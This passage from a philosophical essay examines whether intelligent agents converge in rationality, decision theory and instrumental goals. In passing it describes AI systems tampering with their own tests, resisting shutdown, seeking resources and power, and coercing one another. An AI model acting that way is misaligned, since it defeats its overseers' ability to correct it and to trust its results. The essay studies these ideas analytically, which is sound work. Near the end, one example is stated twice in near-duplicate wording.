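2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

She can't rank the egg against the album, and a dollar or two doesn't change that. If she reaches the fourth offer, she might accept it. So Gustafsson argues that she should take the album at the third offer, because refusing might leave her with the album and a dollar less but can't get her anything she prefers to the album. If she refuses the second offer, then, she will end up with the album. She can't rank that against the egg minus $2, so she might pay the $2. She should therefore accept the first offer, because refusing might cost her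 $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She pays a dollar, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

She pays only because she treats her own later choices as a risk outside her control. Thornley's policy removes that risk, because having refused to pay $1 she won't pay $2, and having refused the album she won't take it at a cost of a dollar. Gustafsson excludes this policy by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach from it, which makes an option she turned down earlier a sunk cost. Ignoring sunk costs is often good advice, but here remembering what she turned down prevents a loss and doesn't require her to act against any preference. The coffee drinker can't avoid her loss this way, because every plan that saves her dollar makes her act against a preference at some point. This difference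 seems to favour Thornley, at least about what intelligent agents will do, though Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires of them.

In any single series of trades, an agent with this policy behaves as if its preferences were complete. After it swaps the egg for the album, for instance, it acts as though the album were worth at least as much as the egg. But another agent with the same preferences and the same policy might keep the egg, so the policy protects both agents from loss without making them choose alike.

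The dispute also affects the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for them assume Completeness. For Continuity, Gustafsson claims to have only something close to a money pump. Suppose an agent refuses to risk a particular disaster at any odds. It will pay a cent to remove a 10% chance of the disaster, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. Most people would find this excessive, but each cent buys the agent something it wants, so it never suffers a sure loss.

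### How strong is the pressure?

An agent can be open to exploitation and never change, but Arbital gives a reason to expect change. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and pays $50 for each taxi ride. When she gets back to Berkeley $150 poorer, she may well notice the problem. The developers of an AI system that did this would notice too, and a training process that rewards results would favour systems that don't waste money. Neither she nor the developers would need to know the axioms. Arbital concludes that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in an advanced agent, because the agent could also find and remove any incoherence that people could find easily.

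Even so, Arbital doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it takes too much computation. Suppose an agent gives a difficult theorem a probability of 20%. Someone then asks how likely it is that the theorem and a helpful lemma are both true, and the agent sees how the lemma could lead to a proof and answers 60%. These answers are incoherent, since two statements can't be more probable together than one of them alone, but the second is higher only because the agent has thought more about the theorem. Arbital also admits exceptions. An incoherence might do no damage, or developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be a better theory than expected utility that nobody has found yet.

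AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to make its own preferences coherent. It must be able to detect the problem, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, want to become coherent because of that risk, and be able to change its preferences. The coffee drinker might fail the third condition by reasoning that losing $3 must have been good, since it was the sum of three swaps she approved of. Grace thinks agents face some pressure towards coherence, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

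Some institutions survive strong competition despite cyclic preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members who rank three plans. Alice's order is X, Y, Z; Bob's is Y, Z, X; and Carol's is Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards decide by majority vote anyway, presumably because hardly anyone makes money by exploiting such cycles; people who want to cheat a company usually lie to it instead.

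Removing a cycle can also look like a mistake to the agent that has it. Suppose the coffee drinker designs a successor that shares her preferences for A over B and B over C but, to avoid the cycle, prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. She prefers C to A, so to her the successor is spending money to get something worse.

Krueger doubts that AI systems must become more rational as they become more capable. In *Let's talk about convergent rationality*, he gives the example of a program that learns to classify images and could get a perfect score by altering the test so that every image belonged to the same class. An agent that wanted accuracy above all would do this if it could, but in Krueger's experience ordinary learning algorithms don't, even when they have the opportunity. If greater capability always brought greater rationality, a sufficiently powerful classifier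 would eventually tamper with its test. Krueger suspects that self-improvement has limits, and compares it to repeatedly adding 1 to a number, which never reaches ω, the first infinite ordinal.

A comment on the essay describes an agent that, at every moment, cares only about the next hour. If it builds a successor, it will build one that cares only about the first hour after its construction. The hour that matters no longer moves forward in time, but the successor still ignores everything after it and has no reason to change. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agrees that advanced systems will probably pursue goals competently, but his reason is that people have goals and goal-directed systems are the kind they know how to build to achieve them. If he is right, the systems will resemble one another mainly because of what their makers want, rather than because of the threat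 of sure losses.

### Why the axioms leave goals open

Even if every intelligent agent satisfied all four axioms, they would not have to share any goals. Take an agent that satisfies them and reverse all its preferences, so that it prefers Y to X wherever it used to prefer X to Y. The reversed agent satisfies them too. Its utility function is the old one multiplied by −1. No argument from the axioms can therefore favour a final goal over its opposite, and a paperclip maximiser is as safe from money pumps as a paperclip minimiser. (Both may want steel or money, but that is a question about means.)

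The axioms don't restrict behaviour unless we limit what an agent can care about. AI Impacts explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The coffee drinker who lost $3 would be coherent if she wanted to swap cups three times and pay for each swap. A robot that lay on the floor twitching could be maximising a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest.

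Grace doesn't expect many agents to end up like this. She thinks an agent under pressure to become coherent will usually turn into a less conflicted version of what it already was. In her example, a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less, so it will probably pursue its goals more effectively. This is plausible, but it gives little support to convergence. Two such creatures could settle on different prices, such as eleven and fourteen, and a creature that already wanted to ride a dolphin would still want to.

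### Measuring coherence in AI models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models' choices fitted their utility functions better and contained fewer cycles. More capable models also had more similar utilities.

That similarity is the most direct evidence so far for convergence on values, but it could also come from similar training. The models learned from much of the same text, and their developers trained them to be similar kinds of assistant. Separating the two explanations would require equally capable models with very different training. Forced choices are also a poor test of Completeness. A model that has to pick the egg or the album will pick one, and if it picks each about half the time, it could be indifferent or have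 a preferential gap. To find out which, an experimenter could add a dollar to one side and see whether the proportions change.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, uses "incoherence" in a different sense. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but in several,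 larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

Incoherence, measured as variance's share of total error, can rise while total error falls. If squared bias drops from 12 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, total error falls from 16 to 2, but incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. The measure also provides little information about preferences, since an agent with perfectly transitive preferences would count as incoherent if it guessed at hard questions.

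The paper grew out of an informal survey by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which people tended to judge more intelligent entities less coherent. They rated a thermostat, for example, as more coherent than Google. Critics objected that the survey conflated having a single simple goal with not working against oneself. Google has many largely unrelated projects, but it is far better at most of them than it was when it had ten employees. A student who memorises a theorem without relating it to the rest of her mathematics likewise becomes more capable, though her knowledge becomes less integrated. She might gain more from learning another theorem than from spending the evening working out how it all fits together.

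## Can a principle of choice recommend its own abandonment?

An agent that never suffers a sure loss may still do worse than it would with a different rule of choice, because others can predict its choices. By its own rule, it then has a reason to replace that rule. If every rule except one had this defect, intelligent agents that noticed the defect would all end up with the remaining rule.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks what it shows about a theory if following it makes its own aims harder to achieve. As Adams (1989) summarises his distinctions, a theory is directly self-defeating if doing what it recommends undermines its aims, and indirectly self-defeating if trying to follow it, or being disposed to, undermines them. Either can happen to one person or to a whole group. Parfit's main example is the self-interest theory, which holds that each person's supremely rational aim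 is that their own life go as well as possible.

### Useful beliefs and true ones

Suppose a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The man can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he thinks will be worse for him. Once he was home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. Both know this, so he spends the night in the desert. He has done nothing against his own interests, but the self-interest theory is indirectly self-defeating for him, because he would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

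Parfit denies that the theory fails by its own standard. Under the theory, the man's aim is to have a good life, not to be purely self-interested, and he should become trustworthy if he can. If that requires believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him, the theory implies that he should acquire the belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe something else, and he thinks such a theory could still be true. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) opposes his view that indirect self-defeat need not be a fault in a moral theory.

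A belief also isn't true just because the theory recommends it. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow the island up. The slave makes himself into someone who visibly ignores all threats and believes that doing so is always rational. This will probably protect him, because the master now has nothing to gain by threatening him. But one day the master forgets this, demands a coconut and repeats the threat. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit says it was rational to acquire the belief but not to act on it that day.

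If everyone had reason to adopt the same principle, that would support convergence even if the principle were false. But the self-interest theory doesn't give everyone reason to adopt the same one. The man in the desert has reason to become honest, whereas a gifted liar might have reason to seem honest and cheat when it is safe.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the best-known case of an agent whose choices others can predict. The agent faces two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other closed, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

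*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out the argument for each answer. If someone takes both boxes, the predictor probably foresaw it, so the closed box is probably empty. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains.

Evidential decision theory follows the first argument. It weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act:

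- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

These are also the average winnings of people who make each choice. Causal decision theory instead evaluates an act by what it would cause. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability q, it expects $1,000,000q from one box and $1,000,000q + $1,000 from both, so it takes both whatever q is. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that a causal reasoner treats its act as independent of all predictions about it because its causal model leaves out its own decision procedure.

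The predictor doesn't have to be uncanny. With these prizes, evidential decision theory recommends one box as soon as her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that such modest predictors are feasible and that it is rational to take both boxes when facing one. A nearly perfect predictor, on this account, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and then causal decision theory recommends one box. The participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she thinks each equally likely, taking one box has a half chance of causing the million to be there and a half chance of costing $1,000. (This works only if the simulated participant wants the real one to be rich.)

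Evidential decision theory also has awkward cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. If choosing to smoke is evidence of the lesion, the theory implies that people should not smoke, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer.

### When a causal reasoner rewrites itself

A causal reasoner that knows it will face the predictor next week has good reason to commit now to taking one box. The prediction hasn't been made yet, so the commitment will cause the predictor to put the million in. The reasoner expects to gain $979,000 by committing and would pay nearly that much for a device that enforced the commitment. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes one-boxing as the best policy from this earlier point of view.

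But binding itself helps an agent only with predictions made afterwards. Suppose two identical causal reasoners will face the boxes on Friday, and the predictor examines both on Tuesday. One gets a chance to rewrite itself on Monday and commits to taking one box. The other gets its chance on Wednesday, sees that it can no longer affect Tuesday's examination, and leaves itself free to take both boxes. Neither has made a mistake by the causal rule. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), make the general point that under causal decision theory, an agent should stop using the theory for future dilemmas but keep using it for any already under way.

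Self-correction therefore leads to a rule that depends on when the agent adopted it. An agent that rewrote itself on Monday will honour commitments it would have wanted to make on Monday, but will still reason causally about any prediction whose causes were complete by then. It has no causal reason to remove this dependence later. Two agents that started from the same theory can end up with different rules, each reflectively stable, because they rewrote themselves at different times.

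*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a case in which being able to rewrite itself doesn't help a causal reasoner. A researcher has an agent's original source code and is deciding whether to release a virus and demand money to remove it. The agent still has time to rewrite itself, but the researcher can work out from the original code whether it would. If the agent would rewrite itself to refuse payment, the researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus. But a causal reasoner assumes it can't influence the researcher's judgement of the original code, so it doesn't rewrite itself, and it pays. The paper concludes that systems like this would not converge on a satisfactory way of making decisions, and that evidential reasoners have similar trouble.

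A defender of causal decision theory can borrow Parfit's answer and say that the rationality of becoming a one-boxer on Monday doesn't show that taking one box on Friday is rational, just as the slave's good bet doesn't show that he should have kept the coconut. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. Parfit thinks we can hope for that but not assume it. Whatever is rational, a self-modifying agent that starts with causal decision theory does tend to replace it, though not always with the same thing.

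### Choices that undo themselves

A rule of choice can also become unstable during a single decision. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be.

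If the man decides to go to Aleppo, his decision is evidence that Death is waiting there, so according to causal decision theory he should stay in Damascus. Once he decides to stay, he has evidence that Death is in Damascus, so he should flee to Aleppo. He changes his mind because of what he learns from his own decision.

Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable options. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once the agent supposes that its decision to take that option is final. Neither city is a ratifiable choice. But if the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict, tossing it is ratifiable, because he would then think Death equally likely to be in either place. If Death can predict the coin too, no option is ratifiable.

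Too many options can also pass the test. Suppose a friend of the man's predicts where he will go and waits there with a fast horse. If the man settles on Damascus, his friend is probably in Damascus, and the same is true of Aleppo. Both choices are ratifiable, so two equally intelligent men could choose different cities. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, since anyone who had settled on one box would expect to gain $1,000 by also taking the other. The test therefore removes some instability within a choice, but a causal reasoner that passes it still has a reason to commit in advance to taking one box.

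### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to avoid this. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function gave a different output. If the predictor worked by running the same function, her prediction would change too, even if she made it before the agent existed. The agent therefore takes one box without first having to bind itself. It also smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't depend on the function's output. Death will be in whichever city the agent chooses, so it stays in Damascus and avoids the journey.

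Functional decision theory recommends taking one box even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. William MacAskill objected to this kind of advice in 2019 with a harsher example. An agent can take a box that contains a live bomb or pay $100 for an empty one. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would choose the empty box, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the box with the bomb, since an agent whose decision function outputs that choice almost never finds a bomb and saves the $100. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong when the bomb is in full view. As in the coconut example, a good policy leads to a fatal act.

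Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather be miserable than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have them. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. For example, whether two calculators that print opposite signs compute the same function depends on what their users mean by a minus sign. So agents that all accepted functional decision theory could still disagree about which predictors were running their function.

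Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to choose the policy that looked best before it had any evidence and stick to it. For example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that gives heads a prior probability of 0.5 expects $4,950 from the policy of paying, so it pays even after it sees tails. Most people find this hard to accept, since the agent already knows it won't get the $10,000.

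This makes priors more important for convergence. A second agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 0.005 would expect to lose $49.50 from the same policy, so it refuses to pay. When the coin lands tails, the two agents agree completely about what happened but still act differently. Even if evidence makes their beliefs converge, their policies still depend on their priors.

### When a whole group follows the same principle

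A principle can serve each agent as well as possible and still be bad for all of them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser must each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each cell below shows millions of paperclips first, then millions of staples.

| | Staple maximiser cooperates | Staple maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximiser cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
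| **Paperclip maximiser defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets a million more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect for this reason, each gets one million instead of the two million they would get if both cooperated. In Parfit's version, two prisoners each get ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent.

In such cases, the self-interest theory is directly self-defeating for the group. Parfit still holds that it doesn't fail by its own standard, because it is a theory of what is rational for each person, and each prisoner saves himself two years by confessing. If the prisoners were choosing a code for everyone to follow, then by the theory's own standard they should vote against adopting the theory. But it was never meant to be such a code. Someone could defend a paperclip maximiser's rule in the same way.

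Parfit's verdict on common-sense morality is different. Most people believe that they should give priority to their own children. Suppose two parents, who can't communicate, can each save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a greater harm. If both protect their own, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit thinks this is a fault in the theory, because morality is supposed to answer the question of how we should all act. He concludes that people who hold this morality should revise it and give their own children no priority in such cases, if enough others do likewise. (He makes an exception where this would be incompatible with loving one's children.)

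Self-defeat is therefore a fault by a theory's own standard only if the theory is meant to succeed at the level where it fails. Correcting this fault brings moral theories closer together, since the revision gives both parents a common aim, but it doesn't affect an agent that isn't looking for a collective code.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier tried to derive moral constraints from self-interest alone. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts straightforward maximisers, who always take whichever option is best for them, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, as long as they themselves benefit. He argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and therefore rational to act like one, even when defecting would be better for them. Parfit's coconut example is an objection to inferring that an act is rational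 from the fact that it was rational to become disposed to do it.

Gauthier doesn't assume that people are transparent, only that they can read one another fairly well. With the payoffs in the table, let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and gets exploited. The average payoffs are:

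- Constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q.
- Straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.90 and 1.04, so straightforward maximisers do better. Agents who are equally intelligent and equally good at reading others should therefore adopt different dispositions depending on how many constrained maximisers are around them.

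### Cooperation by proof

Programs might read one another much better than people do. If each player submits a program that can inspect the other's source code, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would do well together, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one would make them defect.

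Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program, FairBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, it might seem that each would wait for the other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B that the second does:

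1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will cooperate, so B is true. If B has a proof, A is true.
2. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof.

Both programs find a proof and cooperate. Neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because a FairBot whose formal system proves only truths never cooperates with a defector. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium.

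The two programs can cooperate without having the same code or even compatible axioms. A FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent, so the agents described earlier who disagreed about its consistency could still cooperate. They also don't need to share any goals. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could both submit FairBot and each get two million instead of one.

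FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it misses a chance to get three million. PrudentBot, another program in the paper, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. This need not be unkind, since Barasz and colleagues point out that in some situations the unconditional cooperator is something like a cold virus, and nobody feels obliged to repay a virus by spreading it.

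No program is best against all opponents, since for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither could get more by changing alone. The proof shows that agents with different goals can sustain a shared constraint, but not that they must. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players would cooperate because they would reason alike. His argument assumes something close to what the convergence thesis is meant to prove.

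### Bargaining towards common values

Some people who discuss these decision theories conjecture, more ambitiously, that sufficiently wise agents would all pursue the same mixture of everyone's values. Imagine agents that are too far apart to communicate but know each other's goals and decision procedures. If each cares about some things the others control, each could work out the best bargain between them and act on it if it predicted that the others would do the same. The paperclip maximiser would make some staples, and the staple maximiser would make some paperclips.

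An observer might see them all working towards the same mixture, but their final goals would be as different as before. The paperclip maximiser would make staples only because this led to more paperclips elsewhere. It would have nothing to offer a paperclip minimiser, since every gain for one is a loss for the other.

Even agents with something to trade may have many possible bargains. Suppose one joint plan yields 6 million paperclips and 2 million staples, another yields 2 million paperclips and 6 million staples, and without an agreement each agent gets 1 million of what it wants. Both agents would do better under either plan than without an agreement. According to Barasz and colleagues, counterparts of FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems but give no insight into how to resolve them.

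John Nash's bargaining rule picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here that means tossing a fair coin between the plans, which gives each side 4 million on average. Another rule could maximise the total instead, but its result would depend on whether the agents counted staples singly or by the box. The agents would have to converge on a bargaining rule before converging on a mixture, and each would prefer a rule that favoured its own goal.

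The result also depends on power. Suppose the staple maximiser could secure 4 million staples by itself and leave the other with no paperclips. Nash's rule then selects the plan with 2 million paperclips and 6 million staples. Häggström (2021) describes a more extreme case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip the stronger AI comes across. If it obeys, it gets a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser calculates that obedience leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its final goal. The two agents then share a goal, but only because one could threaten the other.

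Häggström notes that this threat works on a causal or evidential reasoner but apparently not on one that follows functional decision theory, because that reasoner would refuse so that threatening it isn't worthwhile. If the captor had already committed to carrying out its threats, it and the reasoner could end up like the people on Parfit's island.

All of this assumes the agents can read one another. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when asking whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Agents that never meet would be in a worse position, because they would have to guess from their priors who else exists and what those others want. An agent that expected most distant minds to want staples would act on a different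 mixture of goals from one that expected them to want paperclips, and neither would ever observe the minds it was bargaining with.

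## Do agents with different goals come to want the same means?

Agents that never bargain with one another may still behave alike, because some things are useful for almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both need steel, electricity and time. This is called instrumental convergence. It doesn't depend on the regress of reasons, because an agent can work out how to get more paperclips or staples without asking why they are worth having.

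The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote two early papers on the idea in 2008. He argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", tendencies they will have unless someone deliberately counteracts them. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both Omohundro and Bostrom expect such a system to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

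### Bostrom's list

Bostrom lists five such means. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with different goals would stop working toward the current ones (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this). Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals may matter more than surviving, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as another copy has the same goals.

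Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions. But they also take time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. Bostrom allows for exceptions here too. The Luddite weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which produced cloth more efficiently but made their skills worthless.

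The last item is resources. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring them. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent can get resources without effort and has nothing better to do, it will keep checking. Similarly, an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from other solar systems to defend it. This depends on how hard resources are to acquire. Expansion is easy for an agent that can build self-copying spacecraft and has no rivals, but it may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology, or for one that arrives after others have taken everything.

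### Two doors and three outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of Bostrom's informal argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

An agent has to go through one of two doors and can't come back. The left door leads to outcome a, and the right door leads to a choice between b and c. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same distribution, say uniform between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should go left only if a has the highest reward, so the right door is best two times in three. If the right door led to 999 outcomes instead of two, it would be best 999 times in a thousand.

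The theorem holds without independent draws. Three rewards, such as 9, 5 and 0, can be distributed among the outcomes in six ways, and the 9 is behind the right door in four of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, whichever rewards we start with, at least as many arrangements favour the right door as the left.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it, roughly, as the most reward an agent could get from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. Power is 1/2 behind the left door, the average of one draw from the uniform distribution, and 2/3 behind the right door, the average of the larger of two draws.

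Being shut down is like going through the left door. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, and the final screen never changes. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions the best policy avoids immediate death, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's usual score. They conclude that such an agent would generally stop people from switching it off if it could.

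The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy, which real systems in complicated environments rarely do. In the result about shutdown, the agent also cares only about its average reward in the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would get nothing from having more options later. Counting arrangements also treats them all as equally likely, whereas developers try to choose a good goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking.

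Optimal agents don't always go where they would have more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the more powerful of two positions is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals and a detour for the rest.

### Useful to have or rational to pursue?

Gallow's main objection to Bostrom is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take time that Gallow values more than the money, and would probably fail. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

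One could reply that getting technology and resources would have so few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent that it might as well get them. Gallow answers that a drawback is simply something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is already assuming something about its desires. If the agent wants above all to be calculating digits of π, an hour spent on anything else may be a serious loss to it.

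Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if we drew its desires at random. Every complete way the world might turn out is equally desirable on average, and how much the agent likes one is independent of how much it likes another. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the example of the two doors, where the right door's advantage came entirely from the agent's opportunity to choose again later. If the right door led instead to a coin toss between b and c, it would lose that advantage, because the average of two random rewards is higher than a third exactly half the time.

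Gallow does find that, in one-off choices with three or more options, an agent whose desires follow a normal distribution is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each have a certain outcome and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss averages two rewards, so it is less likely than a single outcome to be extremely good. The agent picks it about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. Gallow points out that this bias doesn't favour the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent doesn't know what it will decide afterwards, so becoming more intelligent probably leaves more to chance.

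When the agent makes a series of choices, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping its desires and towards acts that give it more choices later. But the bias towards more choices works against the bias towards predictability. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that more plans begin with a power-seeking step than without one, which favours such steps, but that plans with this first step also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

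Random desires of this kind are unusual, though. A paperclip maximiser ranks worlds by a single feature, and human goals usually have some such pattern too. If most agents wanted more of something physical, steel and energy would be useful to them far more often. That seems a sensible assumption about many machines people might build, but it is still an assumption about their goals, and Bostrom's argument was meant to work without knowing them.

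Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument depends on the idea that power or resources promote an agent's goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. On a probabilistic account, which is close to Bostrom's own wording, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This leaves open what we should compare the act with. Buying a steelworks makes a million paperclips more likely than doing nothing does, but perhaps less likely than repairing the machine that bends the wire. On a fit-based account, roughly, an act promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the agent wants. Buying a steelworks doesn't itself produce any paperclips, so it isn't obvious that it promotes the goal in this sense. Sharadin is sceptical that either account can support the dangerous kind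 of convergence.

### How much does power predict?

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He compares positions by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. If position X offers everything that Y offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose X than Y. If X widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose X and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

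This covers some of the items on which Gallow found no bias. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as many options. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, since the agent can ignore it. Both cases are idealised, as Tarsney says, and most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

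In those cases there may be no answer to which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers:

- Veto: it rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- Boost: it raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

Suppose four outcomes are possible, and an agent can choose either a veto, which rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, or a boost, which gives one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is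 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost, so it prefers the boost. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. We would first have to know something about how their goals arose.

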